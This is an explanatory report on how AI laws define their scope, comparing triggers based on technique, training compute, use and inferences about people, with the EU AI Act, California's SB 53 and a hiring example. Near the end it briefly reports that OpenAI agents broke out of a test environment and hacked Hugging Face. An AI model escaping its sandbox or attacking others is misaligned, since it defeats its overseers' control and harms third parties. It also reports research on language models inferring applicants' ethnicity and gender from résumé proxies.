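# Regulating what an AI system infers about people rather than the technique it uses

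## What is an inference about a person, and how can it trigger a rule?

The trigger of a law on artificial intelligence (AI) is the condition in its text that determines which computer systems the law covers. Lawyers treat this as a question of material scope, which is what a law regulates, as opposed to whom it binds, where, and from what date.

One possible trigger for a rule is what a system concludes about people, for example that an applicant will probably quit within a year or that a customer has diabetes. Such conclusions are inferences, and computers drew them long before the present generation of AI. According to the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), a report for the committee that oversees the organisation's data protection treaty, the first profiling systems were expert systems, which apply rules written by people, and their logic was fairly transparent.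 Machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples, made profiling much more powerful and much harder to follow. So a law about machine learning and a law about profiling cover different sets of systems, though the sets overlap a good deal.

### Four kinds of trigger

A technique-based trigger names how developers build a system, for example with machine learning.

A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do. Legislators often estimate this from the amount of computation used to train the model, which is easy to define and measure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of computation has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then evaluate it, report on it and monitor incidents.

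A use-based trigger depends on the task or sector, as in California's 2025 employment rules. The rules cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a human make one, according to the definition quoted in *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Both a simple scoring program and a neural network can therefore qualify.

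An inference-based trigger depends on what the system concludes or predicts about a person. The best-known example is "profiling" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its *CHAPTER I General provisions* define profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets European case law to mean that an inference about such a person is itself personal data, even if the person supplied none of the information it was drawn from.

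In *Are profiling and automated decision making the same thing?*, the lawyer Zetoony (2021) illustrates the difference with a program that admits only people over 18. If the program reads the date of birth that someone typed into a form, it makes an automated decision but evaluates nothing about the person. If it estimates age from online behaviour, it profiles the person, though it might admit the same people. An organisation that estimates everyone's age and does nothing with the estimates has still profiled them.

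In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised), Schuett sorts the sources of AI risk into technical approaches, applications and capabilities, which correspond to technique, use and capability in this report. He has no separate category for what a system infers about people. He puts facial recognition under applications and automated decision-making under capabilities. He also recommends combining elements, and his sample clause covers facial recognition systems for law enforcement that use supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Real laws also combine triggers, so the four kinds of trigger describe parts of a law more often than whole laws.

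### Three meanings of one word

"Inference" has three meanings in this field, and they get mixed up constantly.

In everyday use, an inference is a conclusion. From here on, "inference" on its own means a conclusion about a person. The legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt use the word this way in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* when they discuss predictions of people's behaviour, preferences and private lives. They argue that data protection law fails to protect people from the risks of these predictions.

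Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model, and "inference compute" to mean the computation this takes. The Council of Europe's report explains the difference between training a model and using it with the example of an estate agency that wants to predict house prices. The agency writes a formula in which price equals one parameter times the surface area, plus another times the number of bedrooms, and so on for nearby shops, pollution and age. Training is the search for the parameter values that best match the prices of houses already sold. After that, the agency enters the details of a new house and gets a predicted price. This second phase is inference in the engineers' sense, and it can happen without the model producing any conclusion about a person.

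Legal definitions of AI also use the verb "infers". Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page and in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act as consolidated in July 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "infers how" refers mainly to how developers build the system, which either learns from data or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded. Software that only executes rules defined by people falls outside the definition.

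The verb "infer" therefore works much like a technique-based trigger. A spam filter, one of the Commission's examples, infers in the Act's sense, but its conclusions are about e-mails. A hand-written program that labels tenants "unreliable" produces conclusions about people but does not infer in the Act's sense. Confusingly, the same article later uses the verb in its everyday sense, when it defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data such as facial images.

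### One employer, three ways to shortlist

Suppose an employer has two hundred applications for one job and wants a shortlist of five. It could do this in three ways.

- Version (a) is a points rule. A manager writes it by hand: two points for each year of relevant experience, three for a certificate, minus one for each gap in employment. The computer adds up the points.
- Version (b) is a statistical model. It learns from the records of past employees and predicts which applicants will leave within a year. The five with the lowest risk go through.
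- Version (c) is an agent. The employer gives it the files and tells it to pick the best five.

An agent here is a system in which a model takes a series of actions with tools or accounts to reach a goal. (California's employment rules use "agent" to mean someone who acts for an employer.) The agent in version (c) runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with task-specific ones like version (b), where the training data already define the job. The same general-purpose model that ranks applicants may also write children's stories and debug code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 52 definitions of general-purpose AI and its subtypes across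 seventeen jurisdictions. Most describe what a model produces, and few capture its generality.

In version (c), the company that develops the model or system is its "provider" under the AI Act, and the employer that uses the system is its "deployer".

Version (b) can contain more than one inference, though it looks like the simplest case. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses an almost identical system. The model forecasts that an applicant will not stay long, and the employer takes this as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, the judgement of character may be baseless, because people also leave because of bad conditions or for better offers.

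Mukundan and colleagues give a short argument for why more data of the same kind will not help. Let *o* be everything in the records, including who left, and let *z* be the hidden quality, diligence. Any joint account of the two has the form p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o), where p(o) is the pattern in the records and q is an assumption about how diligence relates to them. Summing over all values of z gives p(o) whatever q is, so two employers could hold opposite views about the diligence of early leavers and both fit the records perfectly. Only evidence from outside the records or a defensible assumption could decide between them. For a legislator, this means "the inference" in version (b) might be the forecast, the judgement of character, or both, and a good trigger makes clear which.

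### Overt and latent inference

The forecast in version (b) is an overt inference, which is a conclusion that the system states, scores or stores as a label. If the agent in version (c) writes that candidate 14 "seems likely to relocate", that is also an overt inference.

Version (c) also allows for latent inference, which is information about a person's trait that a model encodes internally, and may use, without stating it. This ranges from information that the model encodes but doesn't use to information that changes the result. Models draw latent inferences from proxies, pieces of data that can stand in for a trait because they are correlated with it. For example, an applicant who leaves out their name, photograph and gender may still mention a dance class or a second language. California's rules define proxies similarly, but cover only traits that the state's employment discrimination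 law protects (DCI Consulting, *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet*, 2026).

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much such details reveal. They generated 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. This made 4,000 variants, and for any given job, only these details differed. They then asked 18 language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130. The models inferred gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies taken together.

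The details also affected which résumés scored highest. In one test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers compared how often each of the eight groups got the top score for a job. Résumés with Chinese male markers had an average rank of 2.25, and those with Malay female markers averaged 6.64.

This makes latent inference in version (c) plausible but does not prove it. The models guessed gender and ethnicity because the researchers asked them to. When they scored résumés, they may have reacted to a hobby directly, for example by treating membership of a robotics club as useful experience, without inferring gender. Tan and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. When they tested four models with résumés that differed only in the stated language, for jobs with no language requirement, the Chinese version still won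 most often in all four. The résumés were also synthetic and the markers deliberately stereotyped, so the results show how easily models can be swayed but are weak evidence of how much discrimination happens in real hiring.

The law treats the two traits differently. Ethnicity is among the GDPR's special categories, the kinds of personal data that Article 9 protects most strictly, along with health and political opinions, but gender is not. Discrimination law covers gender. In California, an employer's automated system may break state law if it harms applicants on the basis of gender, race or disability, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

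The table shows which trigger catches which version.

| Trigger | (a) Points rule | (b) Model of who will leave | (c) Agent on a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: machine learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability: training computation above a threshold | No | No | Yes, if the underlying model is above it |
| Inference: a conclusion about the applicant | Only if the total stands for a judgement, such as reliability | Yes | Yes for what the agent states; unclear for gender or ethnicity it never mentions |
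| Use: hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on a law's exact wording. Version (b) uses machine learning in the ordinary sense, but the AI Act might not cover it. The European Commission excludes from the Act's definition of an AI system any system whose performance can be achieved with "a basic statistical learning rule", and its remarks on logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone will leave, are hard to interpret. Version (a) is simple enough to fall outside the definition, but *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) reports a dispute about more complex rule-based systems, which can be just as opaque as learned ones. The capability row has a different problem, which is that a threshold puts duties on the model's provider whether or not anyone uses the model to hire.

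### What makes a good trigger

A trigger can apply to the right system and still be bad law. Schuett set out six requirements for legal definitions, which can be used to evaluate triggers.

- Not over-inclusive: the definition leaves out cases that need no regulation, given the aim of the rule.
- Not under-inclusive: it takes in the cases that do need regulation.
- Precise: one can tell clearly whether a particular case falls under it.
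- Understandable: it stays close to the natural use of words, so that people without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle.
- Practicable: deciding a case takes little effort and only the information that people typically have.
- Flexible: it can accommodate technical progress, because it rests on things that are unlikely to change soon.

The requirements do not all have the same force. Schuett derives the ban on over-inclusive definitions from the principle of proportionality, and the demand for precise and understandable ones from legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the United States. A rule that violates these principles can be void. Under-inclusive definitions make a rule less effective, while practicability and flexibility are matters of good legislative practice. Schuett looked only at EU and US law, and he calls his verdicts subjective. He judges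 technical approaches, applications and capabilities all to be under-inclusive, and gives no verdict on inferences.

The shortlisting example shows how the requirements conflict. If a rule meant to prevent unfair rejections is triggered by the use of machine learning, it covers a chess program, which does not reject applicants, but misses version (a), where the deduction for employment gaps may screen out mothers. A trigger based on inferences about people excludes the chess program and can cover the points rule in version (a), but it is harder to apply. An employer or regulator who sees only the five names the agent picked in version (c) cannot tell whether the model took ethnicity into account.

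## What happens when a law names the technique?

A regulator who cannot tell what a model inferred about an applicant can usually still find out how its developers built it. The first draft of the EU's AI Act relied on this. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to define an AI system as software that developers had made with at least one technique from a list, and that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans. The list stood in Annex I, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, and had three entries:

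- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as knowledge bases, deductive engines and expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

The EU's proposed definition of AI listed the techniques it covered, which made it a very clear technique-based trigger. Yet *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing in the series EU Legislation in Progress, called the definition "technology-neutral", perhaps because the list was so long that it favoured no technique over another.

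### The objection that everything is AI

The last entry was the easiest to criticize. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, Glauner (2021) pointed out that any program that computes a mean uses a statistical procedure and would therefore count as AI. He concluded that the definition covered almost all existing and future software. AI built purely in hardware, however, would have fallen outside it. Glauner, who teaches AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, wanted legislators to define specific uses and not refer to AI at all.

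He was right about the wording, but being an AI system carried few duties by itself. Most requirements applied to high-risk systems, which included those with uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applications or assessing creditworthiness. A system's duties depended mainly on the two annexes together, one listing techniques and the other uses. Schuett therefore called the term AI an "empty shell" in the proposal, and he thought it a misconception that the law would apply to any use of Bayesian statistics.

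Within the uses in Annex III, though, Glauner's objection holds. Suppose three managers score each applicant under the employer's points rule from version (a), and the computer averages their scores. On Glauner's reading, the averaging is a statistical approach, and recruitment is in Annex III, so the employer now has a high-risk AI system. If one manager does all the scoring, the employer probably doesn't have one, even though the applicants face much the same risk.

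### From a list to a verb

In November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added a requirement that an AI system infer how to achieve its objectives "through learning, reasoning or modelling", which the Council meant to exclude traditional software. The text kept the list of techniques, and the Commission was to consider every two years whether to amend it.

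In December 2022 the Council narrowed the draft AI Act's definition of an AI system to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, according to *Council of EU*, a European Commission page. This removed statistical approaches. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) reports that the definition itself now named the two remaining approaches, alongside the verb "infers". The final Act kept the verb, but its Article 3(1) names no technique.

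The final definition in the EU AI Act relies mainly on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. The European Commission counts seven elements in the definition, but several exclude very little. All AI systems are machine-based. A system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, even if someone typed in the inputs. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act says only that a system "may" have it.

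As the spam filter showed, a system can meet this definition without concluding anything about people, so Article 3(1) is not an inference-based trigger. The Commission's other examples include a robot arm that learns to grasp objects and software that groups chemical compounds in the search for new drugs. Its guidelines also cite an international standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. A premise can be a fact, a rule, a model or raw data, and neither the premises nor the conclusions have to be about a person. Other provisions of the Act regulate some inferences about people, in certain cases only if they come from biometric data.

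### How technique came back

The two surviving techniques moved to the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page lists them as "techniques that enable inference", and the Commission's guidelines call them "AI techniques" and link the verb "infers" in Article 3(1) to them. So the technique still determines whether the Act applies, although Article 3(1) alone doesn't show this.

The guidelines then exclude four groups of systems.

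| Excluded group | An example from the guidelines | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth | They do not go beyond "basic data processing" |
| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month | They follow fixed instructions |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with preset rules | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
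| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

These exclusions are hard to explain by a single principle. The satellite system is excluded even though it uses machine learning. So is the chess program, which works by search, although the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that bring a system within the definition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the examples in the first version, which the Commission published in February 2025.

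Two of the reasons concern a system's age and performance rather than its technique. The Commission treats many years of use as one indication that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the age of a method should be irrelevant. As for performance, the exclusion for simple prediction, taken literally, would cover an elaborate neural network that predicts which employees will leave no better than the average departure rate does. A useless hiring model would then be exempt from rules that apply to a good one. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples are all plain averages, but its wording allows it.

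### The case of logistic regression

The argument over these exclusions has centred on logistic regression, because banks use it to score borrowers. Version (b) of the shortlisting example, which predicts who will leave within a year, could use it too. For an applicant with characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on, the method first computes a weighted total,

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

and then turns it into a probability of leaving, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The total s is a points rule much like the one in version (a), except that the weights b come from past records and not from a manager. Since p always rises with s, a manager who happened to pick the same weights would rank the applicants in exactly the same order.

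If a law applies only to machine learning, it can cover one system and not another that produces an identical shortlist. A law based on what a system infers treats both the same, as long as the manager's total also represents a judgement about who will leave.

The Commission itself disagreed over whether the definition of an AI system covers logistic regression. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. The resulting sentence excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". ICCL reads this as excluding systems that make optimisation faster, but not a regression that helps to decide who gets public benefits. The guidelines' examples,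 which concern atmospheric physics and satellites, support this narrow reading. But the guidelines go on to say that "those models" do not go beyond basic data processing, which could well refer to the regressions themselves.

Banks and insurers prefer the broad reading. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, says it helped move the Commission towards a narrower definition of AI. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* warned of "indications" that the EU's AI Office might reconsider and bring common statistical methods back into the definition. The committee argues that in a stand-alone regression anyone can see how much each variable counts, that the results are reproducible, and that banks already validate and audit these models under financial supervision.

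These are decent arguments for lighter duties but weaker ones about scope, because Article 3(1) does not mention transparency and a rejected borrower is denied the loan whichever formula the bank used. The committee also concedes that the same regression could form part of an AI system if the bank regularly retrains it inside a larger system that generates its own variables. It says the decisive difference lies "not in the method". If that is right, knowing whether a system uses logistic regression will not settle whether the Act applies to it.

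The answer affects borrowers and has financial consequences. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the definition. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025) objects to the all-or-nothing classification, which it calls a "regulatory cliff", and would prefer scrutiny that increases with a system's autonomy and adaptability.

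### What technique triggers do well

Schuett tested definitions by technique against the six requirements set out earlier. He found them precise, understandable and practicable, because developers know which technique they used and the information is easy to obtain. He also found them both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A definition that names reinforcement learning covers programs that play games, which need no regulation. No single technique accounts for all the relevant risks, and adding more techniques to close the gaps makes the definition over-inclusive again. He gave no verdict on flexibility, because nobody knows which techniques developers will use in future. A broader description would last longer but would be less precise.

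The Act's history supports most of this, and it also suggests that the precision depends on the law naming the technique. The 2021 list clearly covered logistic regression, which is a statistical approach. The list covered too much, but companies could tell that they were covered. The EU then replaced it with a verb, some recital language and a set of exclusions, which reduced the overreach but lost much of the clarity that was the main reason to regulate by technique.

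The best defence of technique triggers starts from this clarity. An engineer can determine whether a trigger covers a system before it has processed any applications, and an inspector can check the answer in the design documents or the code. Neither needs to know what the system concluded about anybody. This is a real advantage over a trigger based on inferences in version (c), where an agent on a general-purpose model returns five names and no reasons.

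Some risks also come from the technique itself. Schuett's example is reinforcement learning, where a system may exploit loopholes in its reward or damage things that the reward leaves out. And some duties make sense only for certain techniques. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under its version of Article 10, high-risk systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data" must meet quality standards for their training, validation and testing data. For other high-risk systems, the standards apply only to testing data. This distinction makes sense because a hand-written points rule has no training data to check. Here the law uses the technique to choose duties for systems it already covers, which is much easier than using it to identify which systems threaten people.

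### Should the law be neutral about technology?

Legal scholars had argued about this long before the AI Act. The usual advice is to make laws technology-neutral, so that they regulate conduct or effects whatever the means. Casey and Lemley, whom Schuett quotes, say that the law needs rules against unsafe driving, not a rule on whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot. In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), Lyria Bennett Moses similarly argues that technology as such is a poor target for regulation, and that the difficulties come from technological change, which leaves older rules uncertain, badly fitted or obsolete.

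Paul Ohm argues for laws that name a technology in *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A neutral law automatically covers inventions its drafters never considered, while a law that names a technology goes out of date. Ohm counts going out of date as an advantage because it pushes the legislature to reconsider the law.

Ohm's argument depends on the legislature actually doing so. The EU reopened the AI Act within two years, but the 2026 amendments to Article 3 left the definition of an AI system unchanged, three months after the German banks had asked for clarification. A neutral rule has a drawback too, because regulators and courts, rather than the legislature, must decide what it means for each new system.

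### China's rules for particular algorithms

China has gone further than the EU in regulating one family of techniques at a time. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022 and cover internet services that use any of five kinds of algorithm, including personalised pushing, ranking and the generation of content. Provisions on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023 and cover services that use techniques such as deep learning and virtual reality to produce text, images, sound or video. Interim measures on generative AI took effect that August. Since September 2025, further measures have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some embedded in the file's metadata.

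This approach is close to what Ohm recommends, with a new set of rules for each new technology, but it makes the rules overlap. A chatbot that answers the public can fall under all four sets because it generates content, uses deep learning to do so and is a generative AI service.

The recommendation rules also show that a rule triggered by a technique can impose a duty about inferences. Platforms must let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and select or delete the tags used to target them. A tag such as "new parent" is an overt inference stored as a label, which the user can delete. The rule helps less when a recommendation model treats someone as a new parent because of what they watch, without storing the tag.

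## What does a capability or compute threshold catch?

Capability-based triggers apply to the most powerful models, regardless of the developers' technique or what people use the models for. The EU and California both measure power by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act imposes transparency duties on every general-purpose model and stricter risk management on those with "systemic risk" (LexisNexis, *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, 2025). The transparency duties start at a modest size. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on whether its training took at least 10^23 operations and on what it can generate (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

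The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in the upper tier, systemic risk, if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria for that decision, which include the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the size or quality of the training data, and compute.

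The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers). Under Article 52, the provider can still argue that its model is an exception. The legal trigger is therefore capability, with compute as evidence of it. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The Commission must amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it, but the text as consolidated in July 2026 still has the original figure.

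### California's line at 10^26

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, has no rebuttable presumption. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53 uses the same verb as the EU when it defines an AI model as a system that can "infer" how to generate outputs, but the compute threshold is almost all that limits the law's scope.

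A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since also enacted laws on frontier models.

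The threshold may soon change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. In November 2026 the state published broader recommendations, including baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

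### How to estimate training compute

Engineers estimate the compute of a planned model with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The table applies the formula to three models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

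| Parameters | Operations | Above 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

With this much training data, a model crosses the EU's upper threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run, though both laws are worded broadly enough to cover it.

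Suppose the employer in version (c) switches its shortlisting agent from the 400-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one to save money. In the EU, only the larger model's provider has systemic-risk duties. The applicants might not notice any difference, because both models can easily rank two hundred résumés.

### Why the same number means less each year

Developers can calculate in advance which side of a compute threshold they will be on, but the link between compute and capability keeps changing.

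The main reason is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

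C = k · log F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The value of k is 0.168, the average from comparisons of different-sized models within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares one training recipe. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold C constant while b rises, log F must fall by 0.297 / 0.168 each year, which means dividing compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

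The sixfold figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1 (no progress) to 50. One Llama family alone gives a rate of 4 and another gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast for small and large models.

Even so, a moderate rate of improvement soon undermines a fixed threshold. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, they fall 36-fold in two years. With the newest methods, the 8-billion-parameter model from the table would then match a model that had needed 2.6 × 10^25 operations two years earlier, which is above the EU's upper threshold. Any rate above about 3.7-fold a year would also put the equivalent model above that threshold, though small models may well benefit less than this simple calculation implies.

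Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An Anthropic employee clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. If Anthropic counts operations the way SB 53, California's law on frontier models, does, the law doesn't treat most of the company's 2026 models as frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above 10^26 operations, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model separately.

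Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. One commenter in the discussion that backslashN started had estimated that some Claude Opus models used 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's limit, but now thinks that several of them fall below the limit. This is a problem for a threshold that outsiders are supposed to be able to verify, because a journalist or a rejected applicant, unlike a regulator, can't demand the real figure.

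Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher" model, so the student gains some of the teacher's abilities with little training compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations. If the teacher has 400 billion parameters, writing those tokens takes another 8 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter per token. The EU's recital counts the generation of synthetic data, which would include the teacher's writing, but doesn't mention the teacher's training, which might have taken 3.6 × 10^25. California's definition mentions neither. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because this hidden compute would have distorted it.

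Developers can also use more compute after training, as with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes fifty times as much computation as one with 1,000. The extra reasoning can improve the answer without adding to the model's training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Part of that gain came from more reinforcement learning, which counts as training.

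### Should the line go up or down?

Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that may require a new threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make the models below it more capable. But more efficient hardware makes the threshold cheaper to cross, so more companies cross it, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant only for the leading companies.

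How a compute threshold should change over time depends on what "systemic risk" means. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines the category partly by comparison, as models among the most advanced at a given time, and notes that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. On that view, the threshold should keep pace with the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. If the concern is an absolute level of danger, the threshold should fall as better methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

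The United States is having a similar argument. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed safety cutoff at 10^25 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said leading models take about a hundred times as much compute, so the cutoff would burden smaller developers. He may be right about costs, but Kaplan's figures suggest that many leading models are much closer to the cutoff than he said.

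Some developers would prefer to measure capability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and coding. Tests of particular skills also have problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

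### Dangers that need a large model, and dangers that don't

These problems affect how well compute thresholds identify powerful models. A more basic problem for rules about inferences is that lawmakers designed the thresholds for other dangers.

California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition doesn't include profiling. The law is narrow even for the dangers it does address. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment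 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider because it includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A popular chatbot that quietly guesses its users' religion arguably meets that part of the definition. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and profiling isn't, since it is much older than large language models.

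The employer's model of who will leave, version (b), shows how little compute a consequential prediction can take. Suppose it uses logistic regression with 20 characteristics and learns from 100 passes through 5,000 employee records. The formula gives 6 × 20 × 5,000 × 100, or 60 million operations. The EU's upper threshold is more than a hundred million billion times higher. Yet the model predicts how two hundred people will behave, and 195 of them lose their chance of a job as a result.

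Changing the number would not fix this. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would cover the 8-billion-parameter model and most others that can hold a conversation. It would also require small developers to assess risks that their models may be too weak to pose, and version (b) would still fall fifteen orders of magnitude below the threshold.

Compute thresholds still have some use here. The largest models power some of the most popular products, so they may well draw more inferences about more people than any other models. They can also work with messier material than a regression can, such as e-mails, photographs and years of chat history. A law could use the threshold to give their providers additional duties about profiling, but it would need a separate trigger to cover profiling by systems below the threshold.

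### What would a test for trait inference measure?

A more promising idea is to keep the capability trigger but base it on a model's ability to infer people's traits. Article 51 already allows for benchmarks, so a law could in principle cover any model with that ability.

A test could work like this. The tester collects messages from people who have disclosed a trait, such as whether they have children, removes any direct statement of it, and has the model guess. Raw accuracy would mislead, because if 70% of the writers have no children, a program that always guesses "no children" is right 70% of the time. The tester can correct for this with

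gain = (A − B) / (1 − B)

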